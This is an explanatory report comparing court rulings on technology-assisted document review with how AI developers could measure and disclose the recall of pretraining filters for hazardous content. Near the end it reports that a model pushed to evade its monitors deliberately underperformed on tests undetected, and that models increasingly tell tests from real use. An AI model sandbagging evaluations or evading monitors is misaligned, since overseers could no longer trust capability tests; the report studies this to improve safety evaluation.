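In *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), Peck added that courts should not hold technology-assisted review to a higher standard than keyword searches or manual review, because parties would then avoid it for fear of spending more on arguments about it than they saved on reading. In *Hyles v. City of New York*, Peck (2016) refused to make the city use technology-assisted review when it preferred keyword searches. Under these rulings, a judge asks whether the search a party chose was reasonable, even if a better one was available. Holding every method to the same standard can mean a low standard, however, because keyword searches have often had poor recall when researchers measured it.

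### A language model as the reviewer

Schulte v. LinkedIn extended this approach to generative AI in July 2026. LinkedIn ran 25 search strings over the files of 19 employees, which returned 204,444 documents. It planned to use Relativity aiR, a review tool built on a large language model, to classify each document as relevant or not. Nobody trained the tool on labelled examples, but people would check samples of its classifications.

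The plaintiffs, who accuse LinkedIn of monopolising its market, asked the judge, Laurel Beeler, to forbid the keyword step and to have the tool read all the employees' files. They also wanted LinkedIn's elusion estimates, its error rate and the number of people checking the tool. Beeler refused every request. Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026), in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, describe the reasoning:

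- The plaintiffs objected to keyword culling in general but never showed that LinkedIn's 25 strings were too narrow.
- Two employees' files alone came to about 800 gigabytes, so running the tool on everything would have been a substantial burden.
- A request for error figures is "discovery on discovery", meaning an inquiry into how the other side searched. It requires evidence of a "specific deficiency" in what that side handed over, and the plaintiffs had pointed only to the number of documents under review.
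- The parties' earlier agreement required LinkedIn to disclose that it was using technology-assisted review, which it had done.

Peck (2026), in *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, calls this the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final decisions about relevance and sees it as an extension of Da Silva Moore. But the order does not bind other courts, and ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* points out that the plaintiffs never challenged the tool's role in making those decisions. Beeler did not have to weigh any evidence about the model's accuracy, so the ruling is no reason to trust a language model that labels training data.

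### When evidence of errors won a sample

In Winfield, residents challenged New York City's rules for allocating affordable housing. They suspected that the city's reviewers were marking relevant documents as irrelevant and training the software on those mistakes. Their best evidence was five documents that the city had marked irrelevant and meant to replace with blank sheets. A production error had left their text readable. The city admitted that two were "arguably responsive", and Parker thought the other three appeared to be as well. Parker also read 15 documents that the city had first withheld as privileged and then relabelled as irrelevant. Nearly all were relevant to some degree, though most only marginally.

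Parker decided that the errors, together with the low share of relevant documents, justified a closer look, but she did not conclude that the whole process was defective. The reviewers had read about 100,000 documents, the training set contained more than 7,200, and the city had given her a confidential account of its training and validation. She ordered the city to give the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts 300 random documents marked irrelevant in the main review and another 100 from a later review. She refused to make the city disclose the software's cut-off score because the plaintiffs had not explained why they needed it in addition to the samples.

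Comparing 20 known errors with 100,000 documents makes the review look more accurate than the evidence supports. The plaintiffs could not see most of the documents the city had held back, so the 20 were only the errors that happened to be found. The city had produced about 12,500 documents. If 1% of the other 87,500 were relevant, it had missed 875. A random sample is the right way to estimate how many it missed. If 300 documents drawn from all 87,500 contained nothing relevant, the rule of three would limit the misses to about 875, and the reviewers' recall would be at least 93%.

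One day after the Schulte order, another judge in the same district was more willing to let one side check the other's document review. Uber's reviewers had marked only about 10% of documents as relevant, and the Federal Trade Commission argued that they defined relevance too narrowly. Uber replied that its search terms were broad. eDiscovery Today quotes the judge, Thomas Hixson, as saying, "There is no real way to answer that question without data." Hixson ordered the sample of 300 training documents described earlier, partly because Uber could supply it within days and could still retrain the software if the sample showed a problem. The commission had little more proof of missing documents than the plaintiffs in Schulte, so the evidence a challenger needs may depend on the judge and on how easily the other side can answer the challenge.

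### The recall implied by Biomet's figures

In April 2013, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana issued an order in *In re Biomet M2a Magnum Hip Implant Products Liability Litigation* that includes enough numbers to check the judge's decision. Hundreds of patients were suing Biomet over its hip implants. The company had collected 19.5 million documents and used keywords to select 3.9 million of them. Removing duplicates left 2.5 million for predictive coding, an early name for technology-assisted review.

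The plaintiffs wanted Biomet to start again and run the software on all 19.5 million. Biomet had taken random samples, which gave two ranges at 99% confidence. Between 0.55% and 1.33% of the unselected documents were relevant, as were between 1.37% and 2.47% of the whole collection. The order does not turn these figures into recall, but the calculation is short if we take the middle of each range:

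1. The keywords left 19.5 million − 3.9 million = 15.6 million documents unselected.
2. About 0.94% of those were relevant, so the keywords missed about 147,000 relevant documents.
3. About 1.92% of the original 19.5 million were relevant, or about 374,000.
4. The keywords' recall was (374,000 − 147,000) / 374,000, or about 61%.

Combining the worst ends of the two ranges would give 22%, and combining the best ends would give 82%, but neither extreme is likely. Grossman and Cormack also put the figure near 60%, and note that the recall of the complete search must have been substantially lower. If the software then found three-quarters of the relevant documents that reached it, recall fell to 46%, not counting any errors by the reviewers.

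Judge Robert Miller nevertheless ruled that Biomet had met its obligations. He thought a new search would find "a comparatively modest number of documents" and would cost a million dollars or more. The plaintiffs had relied on general studies, including one from 1985 on the poor recall of keyword searches, and on a 95% recall figure for predictive coding that Miller could not trace. Biomet's own samples were better evidence for the plaintiffs' case.

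Estimating the number of missed documents also changes the cost comparison. Biomet expected to spend between $2 million and $3.25 million in total, or about $9 to $14 for each of the 227,000 relevant documents that its keywords had selected. If a new search cost $2 million and found three-quarters of the 147,000 missed documents, each would have cost about $18, which is more than Biomet was already paying, but not vastly more. Although 147,000 documents, or two-fifths of all the relevant ones, is hard to call modest, Miller could still have reached the same decision, since many of them may have repeated what the plaintiffs had.

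Biomet had offered to accept more search terms and to hand over the rest of the 2.5 million documents for checking. The plaintiffs declined, saying they did not know the company's vocabulary well enough to suggest terms. Checking those documents could not have shown what the keywords had excluded. Miller expected Biomet to hand over the non-privileged documents in its random sample, which could show some of what was excluded, and told the plaintiffs to pay for any new search themselves. In August 2013, the court also declined to make Biomet identify the relevant documents in its training set. According to *Court Declines to Compel Identification of Seed Set, Encourages Cooperation* (2013), the court still criticised the company's "unexplained lack of cooperation".

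The law firm Morgan Lewis (2013) objected that the court had focused on precision instead of recall. Beeler still cited the ruling in Schulte thirteen years later, as authority for using keywords before review software.

### Why there is no accepted recall level

The percentages in legal disputes often measure different things, and a judge has approved only some of them.

| Case | Figure | What it measures | Where it came from |
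|---|---|---|---|
| Global Aerospace v. Landow, 2012 | 75% | Apparently the recall of predictive coding | The defendants' proposal |
| Biomet, 2013 | About 61% | Recall of the keyword step | Calculated from Biomet's samples |
| Broiler Chicken, 2018 | 70% to 80% | Recall after keyword culling | The order, as consistent with an adequate review |
| Everlast Roofing v. Wilson, 2025 | 95% | "Accuracy" | The judge |
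| Federal Trade Commission v. Uber, 2026 | 75% | Recall of the software-aided review | Uber's protocol |
| James v. Cerebras, 2026 | At most 3% | Elusion | An agreement between the parties |

Hixson left Uber's 75% in place mainly because the deadline for handing over documents was 11 days away. He did not rule that 75% was enough in general.

Legal targets for recall cluster around 70% because, according to Grossman and Cormack, competent reviewers disagree so often that even a very good review will score only about 70% against an independent reviewer's labels. Lawyers mistook this figure for a pass mark. Grossman and Cormack call a 70% target meaningless unless the party also states what it measured and who set the standard. If a party discards 30% of the documents it has marked as relevant, its recall will be 70% against its own original labels but at most 49% against an independent reviewer's.

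A legal minimum recall for hazardous-data filters would have the same problem. If a regulator demanded 95% recall, a good filter might fail against one outside expert's labels only because experts disagree about borderline documents, and a poor filter might pass if the developer supplied the labels.

The same difficulty arises with other measures. *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (eDiscovery Today, 2026) describes the Cerebras agreement, which caps elusion at 3%. Biomet's keyword step would have met that cap, since the upper end of its elusion range was 1.33%. It could have missed 468,000 relevant documents, which would have put its recall at 33%, and still met the cap.

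Accuracy, the share of all documents that a review labels correctly, is also a poor measure when relevant documents are rare. The National Law Review's *Epic Failures in TAR Collaboration* (2025) reports that the judge in Everlast set the 95% accuracy target after the parties had failed for months to agree on a method. If the judge meant accuracy in the usual sense, a reviewer could have met that target on Biomet's collection by marking every document as irrelevant, which would have been 98% accurate.

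A search with high recall can also return too many irrelevant documents. Grossman and Cormack cite a lawsuit against several airlines in which one defendant handed over 3.5 million documents with 97% recall but only 17% precision. The plaintiffs had to find about 600,000 relevant documents among nearly three million irrelevant ones.

### The argument over disclosure

Parker gives four reasons why courts usually don't interfere with a party's search. Lawyers owe duties to the court and are expected to follow the rules. Details of a search may reveal their strategy. The party knows its own files better than a judge does. Finally, the rules require only reasonable steps. Troutman's *Retaining Control Over Use of Technology-Assisted Review* (2018) adds that some litigators avoid the software because they fear costly disputes about it. It also criticises Parker for ordering samples of irrelevant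 documents for the sake of transparency.

Hixson was not persuaded that such samples would reveal legal strategy. Uber had argued that its labels on irrelevant documents were protected because they reflected its lawyers' thinking. Hixson replied that the labels on relevant documents do too, so Uber's argument would mean that no party ever had to hand over anything.

A stronger reason for disclosure is that the specific-deficiency rule can be circular. As ComplexDiscovery notes, only the searching party has the data to measure elusion, yet its opponent has to show a gap in the search before it can ask for the result. The plaintiffs in Winfield were able to show a gap because of a production error. Others can compare the documents they receive with documents from elsewhere, or check them for missing people and broken e-mail threads, but this works only if they already know something about what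 should be there.

ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) recommends that parties agree on what they will disclose before the search begins. The Cerebras parties agreed to share their prompts, error rates and elusion figures, much the same information that the Schulte plaintiffs failed to obtain by court order. If one party used keywords before the AI tool, the other could also sample the documents the keywords had excluded. Such agreements work when both sides have something to bargain with.

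Parties can also focus disclosure on the wrong thing. Grossman and Cormack see no evidence that arguing over the choice of training documents improves a search, and would rather the parties spent the time on a valid estimate of recall. A published figure can give an opponent false confidence, for example if its margin of error applies to elusion rather than recall.

Lawyers disagree about how much the signing lawyer has to know. Law360's *Discovery Ruling Shows How Extant Rules Mesh With AI Tools* argues that lawyers who negotiate defensible search terms and then use review software comfortably satisfy Rule 26(g). ComplexDiscovery argues that signing requires more when no person reads most of the documents, and that a reasonable inquiry then depends on how the lawyers wrote the prompts, drew samples and recorded the results. The Sedona Conference's *TAR Case Law Primer* (2017) found the case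 law inconsistent and unsettled, and the Schulte and Uber rulings suggest that it still is.

### Does the standard suit hazardous data?

A developer could adopt much of this standard by making a reasonable inquiry, having a named person sign the result, and stopping when the burden of further searching outweighs the benefit. But the legal rules rely on conditions that may not hold for a training-data filter.

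To judge proportionality, a court weighs the cost of finding documents against their value as evidence. Both mainly affect the parties, and the judge favours neither. A developer pays for filtering and loses the harmless documents that the filter removes, while the harm from a missed document may fall on people who have no part in the decision. A developer that counted only its own costs and benefits would therefore stop searching too early. Including the harm to outsiders would correct this in principle, but that harm is harder to estimate than the amount at stake in a lawsuit.

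The argument from cost is also weaker for a developer. Review in Winfield cost about $3.50 a document, and the city expected to pay about $2.76 for each of 90,000 more. At those prices, people could read the clean sample of 576,000 documents for $1.6 million to $2 million, about what a new search would have cost Biomet. If a language model screens a slightly larger sample first, experts need to read only about 640 documents. Even at $100 a document, their review would cost $64,000, plus the cost of running the model and measuring its sensitivity. A developer that can afford to train a large model can hardly call that expense disproportionate.

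A developer that has already trained its model might be tempted to make the same argument anyway. The plaintiffs in Biomet said the company had gambled by spending millions on its search before a court had settled the procedure, but Miller still counted the cost of starting again in Biomet's favour. Biomet had a good excuse, because other courts were already pressing it for documents. A developer that chooses to train before checking its filter has no such excuse. If the expense of retraining counted as a reason to accept the filter, developers would gain by checking late.

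Of these rules, the specific-deficiency rule suits training data least. In a lawsuit, the opponent receives the documents the search found, can question witnesses and can ask a judge for more. Outsiders usually can't see either the flagged or the unflagged documents in a training corpus. The trained model's answers may raise suspicion that the search missed hazardous documents, but a model can also learn a fact from harmless ones. If outsiders had to prove a specific gap before seeing any validation figures, they would almost never see them. The developer should therefore have to show that the search was adequate, without waiting for a challenge.

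Parker's reasons for deference apply only partly to a model developer. A developer knows its own data best and may have good reason to keep details of its filter confidential. But its engineers do not owe a court the duties that lawyers do, and there may be nobody outside the company who can order a second review. Parker's solution to confidentiality would still work. The plaintiffs' lawyers and experts could read the city's samples but not share them more widely, and a developer could give vetted experts access to hazardous documents on similar terms.

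None of this justifies requiring a filter to find every hazardous document. Complete recall is unattainable in a training corpus, as it is in a lawsuit, and nobody could verify it without reading the whole corpus. Trying to catch the last few hazardous documents can also remove a lot of useful text, as happened in the fifth round of the running example.

Peck's warning in Rio Tinto also applies here. If critics attack a developer for reporting 90% recall but ignore one that never measured it, developers will learn not to measure it. Filtering also deserves a fair comparison with other safeguards, such as training a model to refuse hazardous requests, which also fail. A filter with 90% recall may be reasonable as one of several safeguards but inadequate for a model whose weights anyone can download and modify.

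## Writing a claim that an outsider can check

A developer that has to show its search was adequate, without waiting for a challenge, must publish enough for someone else to test the claim. O'Brien and colleagues found that by August 2025 several frontier developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they filtered, how, how much, or how they judged the result.

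### What developers disclose

The training-data passages for newer models are no more specific. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the data as "filtered through our data processing pipeline, including to reduce personal information". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification", but that passage doesn't explain what the classifiers looked for. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* mentions "safety filtering" and gives pornography, violence and child sexual abuse material as examples of what the company removes. The company's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card, and its *Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers them to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card.

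OpenAI disclosed a little more about the open-weight model it released in 2025. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes the company's statement that it filtered pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Casper and colleagues cite a later study that found this filtering ineffective. They add that it is hard to compare with more successful filters because model cards often omit how much data the developer removed and how much computation it used. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the filter missed too many documents or had the wrong target.

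The most detailed company account is still the 2025 post by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which describes their classifiers, test scores and results. It also gives the threshold, 0.939, but outsiders can't interpret that number without the classifier. The post describes an experiment on an unnamed medium-sized model, and it doesn't give the share of the corpus that the filter removed or report any check of the unflagged set.

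Stella Biderman, who worked on the *Deep Ignorance* study, told Fortune that companies keep pretraining details secret for competitive reasons and because of copyright risk. These are stronger reasons to withhold a list of sources or a classifier than to withhold a recall bound, which reveals neither.

Some developers publish their training data. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) released most of its pretraining data, more than 6 trillion tokens. O'Brien and colleagues did not sample their unflagged documents, but they released their data, filtering code and models, so an outsider could. If one unflagged document in 100 is on target, a rate their test set could not rule out, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten.

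### What rules and commitments require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the template for this summary a "common minimal baseline". Developers using it must explain how they removed illegal content, and a narrative description is enough, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. Much hazardous technical text is legal to publish, so a developer could give a full explanation without mentioning such text.

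Public summaries of training content can be vague even about illegal content. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that the company's measures "may include automated filtering, keyword-based rules, hash-matching, and model-based classifiers". The word "may" leaves open whether OpenAI used any of them for this model. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) criticises similar wording from Microsoft, and reports that xAI described no relevant measures in that part of its summary for Grok.

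The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, grades developers' public summaries of training content with a method from Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. Only four developers had published a summary in March 2026, according to the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026). The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* now counts 80 summaries and lists 46 models that appear to need one but for which the researchers found none. GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while several fully open models received an A or A+ for both. The summaries exist largely to help people enforce copyright and data-protection rights, so even an A+ is not evidence that a filter works. The Commission has been able to enforce the rule requiring summaries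 since August 2026, but Mondaq reports that it will not audit the content itself.

The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Its safety chapter lists filtering training data as one possible safeguard, and developers use its documentation form to describe how they selected their data and detected unsuitable sources. In the United States, six companies agreed under the September 2026 White House accord to hire outside auditors by the end of December, Reuters reported that month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so it is too early to know whether the auditors will examine training data.

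Neither the template nor the code sets a required recall figure, and the accord has not yet produced one. As the court cases show, a required percentage would mean little without rules about what to measure and who labels the sample. A regulator could more usefully require developers to publish the details needed to check a recall figure.

### A model claim for the running example

The table shows what such a claim might contain. All the results are invented. The filter's true recall is 98%, but the developer doesn't know this.

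| Part of the claim | What the developer writes | What an auditor would ask | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Version 3, final before sampling began. It covers any document with a passage on the listed topics, in nine languages. Assessors record usable detail separately. | Did anyone change the wording after seeing the sample? | A later edit that turns a missed document into a harmless one |
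| Data sources | One billion documents from the web, licensed collections, code and books. Two million synthetic and contractor-written documents came later, and the recall figure excludes them. | Do the counts match the training logs? | A source in the logs that is missing from the list |
| Filter | Keyword list 7, then classifier 4 with a threshold of 0.02. Together they removed 10 million documents. | Does the same filter flag the same documents when the auditor runs it? | Files that skipped the filter but went into training |
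| Final sample | 50,000 flagged and 1 million unflagged documents, chosen at random after the filter was final. This was the only final sample. | Who chose the random numbers? | A record of an earlier sample that gave a worse result |
| Assessor error | A language model screened the unflagged sample, and experts read the 1,002 documents it marked. The model caught 270 of 300 known hazardous documents. | Where did the 300 come from? | The model misses many hazardous documents that the auditor supplies |
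| Recall | At least 91%, with 95% confidence. The best estimate is 98%. | Does the bound allow for errors in every sample? | Hazardous documents among those the experts dismissed |
| Language and type | For documents with usable detail, recall is at least 19%, and the best estimate is 73%. The filter caught 58 of 60 planted documents in English and 41 of 60 in the other eight languages. | Which groups are too small to support a claim? | A new search in one language that finds many missed documents |
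| Model tests | On a fill-in test, the filtered model scored 27% and the unfiltered one 58%. Guessing scores 25%. Adding back a random 10% of the removed hazardous documents made no clear difference to small models. | Did the testers try further training and written answers? | The filtered model relearns the material almost at once |
| Known gaps | Text inside images, and languages other than the nine. The claim doesn't cover information that a user supplies or the model looks up. | What has the developer learned since it wrote this? | A gap that the developer knew about and left out |

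The 91% combines three bounds, which share the 5% error allowance:

- Of the 50,000 flagged documents, 490 were hazardous, so the filter found at least 88,000 in all (1% chance of error).
- The language model catches at least 85% of hazardous documents (1%).
- Experts confirmed two hazardous documents in the unflagged sample. Allowing for those the model failed to mark, the filter missed at most 8,100 (3%).

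Recall is therefore at least 88,000 / 96,100, or just over 91%. The experts also rated 61 documents as borderline, one unflagged and 60 flagged. Counting all of these as hazardous lowers the bound to just under 91%, so they hardly affect the result.

The figure for usable detail is far weaker because it comes from only 15 flagged documents and 1 missed document. It is still worth reporting because it concerns the documents most likely to help someone do harm.

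The list of sources is easy to get wrong. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra includes public datasets, a web crawl, private data from other companies, conversations with ChatGPT users, synthetic data from earlier models, and material that professionals wrote for training. The crawl ended in about May 2026, but the company collected some data as late as August 6 and released the model on September 3. If a developer had finished checking its filter when the crawl ended, it would have missed the later data. Late additions need their own sample. In the model claim, if experts read 60,000 of the two million later documents and found nothing hazardous, at most about 100 of the two million would be hazardous.

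Anthropic made a comparable omission when it left the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models out of its first Risk Report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic later changed its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low. The bioweapon filters monitored conversations rather than training data, but an incomplete list can undermine a recall claim in the same way.

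The claim also has to name one version of the model. Google (2026) filed a single EU summary for its Gemini 3 Pro family, which includes models as different as Gemini 3 Pro Image and Gemini 3.5 Flash. A recall figure can't cover such a family if the developer adds data for each new model.

### From recall to capability

A safety case can connect the recall figure to a claim about what the model can do. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea to advanced AI in *Safety Cases*. One type of argument they describe is that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe. For a filtered model, it might have four steps:

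1. The filter found at least 91% of the hazardous documents.
2. At most 9% therefore stayed in the training data.
3. A model trained on that share doesn't acquire the hazardous capability.
4. The model therefore can't give a novice meaningful help.

The final sample supports the first step, and the second follows if the list of sources is complete. The third step is the weakest and relies on experiments that add documents back.

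The experiments in the model claim don't test the worst case. The developer added back a random 10% of the removed hazardous documents, which seems to cover the 9% that may remain, but included only about 300 of the roughly 3,000 documents with usable detail that the filter had found. The final sample can't rule out that the filter missed 6,200 such documents. Even adding back all 3,000 would be too few, so the developer first needs a much larger sample or another way to search for usable detail. The experiments also used small models, and a large one may learn more from the same documents.

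Better sampling can't always fix a problem with the third step. If the experiments had shown that even 1% of the hazardous documents was too much, the developer would need a better filter, because this one misses 2%.

A capability evaluation of the full-size model is a separate check on the third step, but a low score isn't conclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could do badly on tests on purpose without the monitors detecting it. It is therefore useful to run the relearning tests described earlier as well as asking the model ordinary questions.

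Outsiders also can't learn much from a high score if they don't know what the filter was meant to remove. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company used classifiers on the training data, but didn't say in its description whether they looked for weapons material. An outsider can't tell whether a weapons filter failed, whether the model inferred dangerous information from harmless science, or whether there was no such filter.

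The fourth step fails if users can supply the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues combined filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a model so that harmful text disrupts its internal processing. This stopped models from answering questions even when the prompt contained the relevant abstract. But every combination of defences failed when the researchers supplied the abstract and also trained the models further on hazardous topics. They point out that a person who can find the right text may not need the model much anyway. A developer that keeps a model's weights private can restrict further training and monitor use, but it can't prevent this attack once it releases them.

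### Letting an auditor see the documents

An auditor who only reads the developer's report has to trust its labels. One who takes copies of the hazardous documents creates another place from which they can leak. The developer can avoid both problems by bringing the auditor to the data:

1. The developer numbers every document and records whether the filter flagged it. It then publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole list, a short code that will no longer match if anyone changes a document or a flag.
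2. The auditor supplies a random number, and a published program uses it to choose the sample. Neither side can pick convenient documents.
3. The auditor works on the developer's premises, on computers with no internet connection, and relabels documents without seeing the experts' decisions.
4. The labels and counts leave the building, and the documents stay.

The developer should publish one fingerprint for the whole list, with a secret random value mixed in. If it published an ordinary fingerprint and flag for each document, anyone could calculate a web page's fingerprint and look up whether the developer considered the page hazardous. For the same reason, the developer should keep the titles and addresses of missed documents private.

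The auditor doesn't have to read much hazardous text. In the example claim, the language model marked 1,002 of the million unflagged documents, and the auditor can reread all 1,002 in a few weeks. To test whether the language model misses hazardous documents, the auditor can add to the sample known hazardous documents that the developer has never seen. The auditor also needs to relabel some of the flagged documents.

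A matching fingerprint proves that the list hasn't changed, but the developer could have trained the model on something else. The auditor should therefore compare the list with the training logs. A stronger check is to rerun a short stretch of training from a saved copy of the model and see whether the result matches.

There is some precedent for giving outsiders confidential access. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the research organisation METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its February 2026 Risk Report. It also saw a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to indicate which conclusions relied on non-public evidence, so readers could see what they had to take on trust. An auditor of a filter should do the same, but needs to sample the data as well as question the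 company.

Publishing the training data, as NVIDIA did with most of its own, lets anyone sample it without permission. If a developer publishes only the filtered corpus, outsiders can check a claim that no more than 8,100 hazardous documents remain. They can't check recall without the documents the filter removed, and publishing those would defeat the purpose of removing them.
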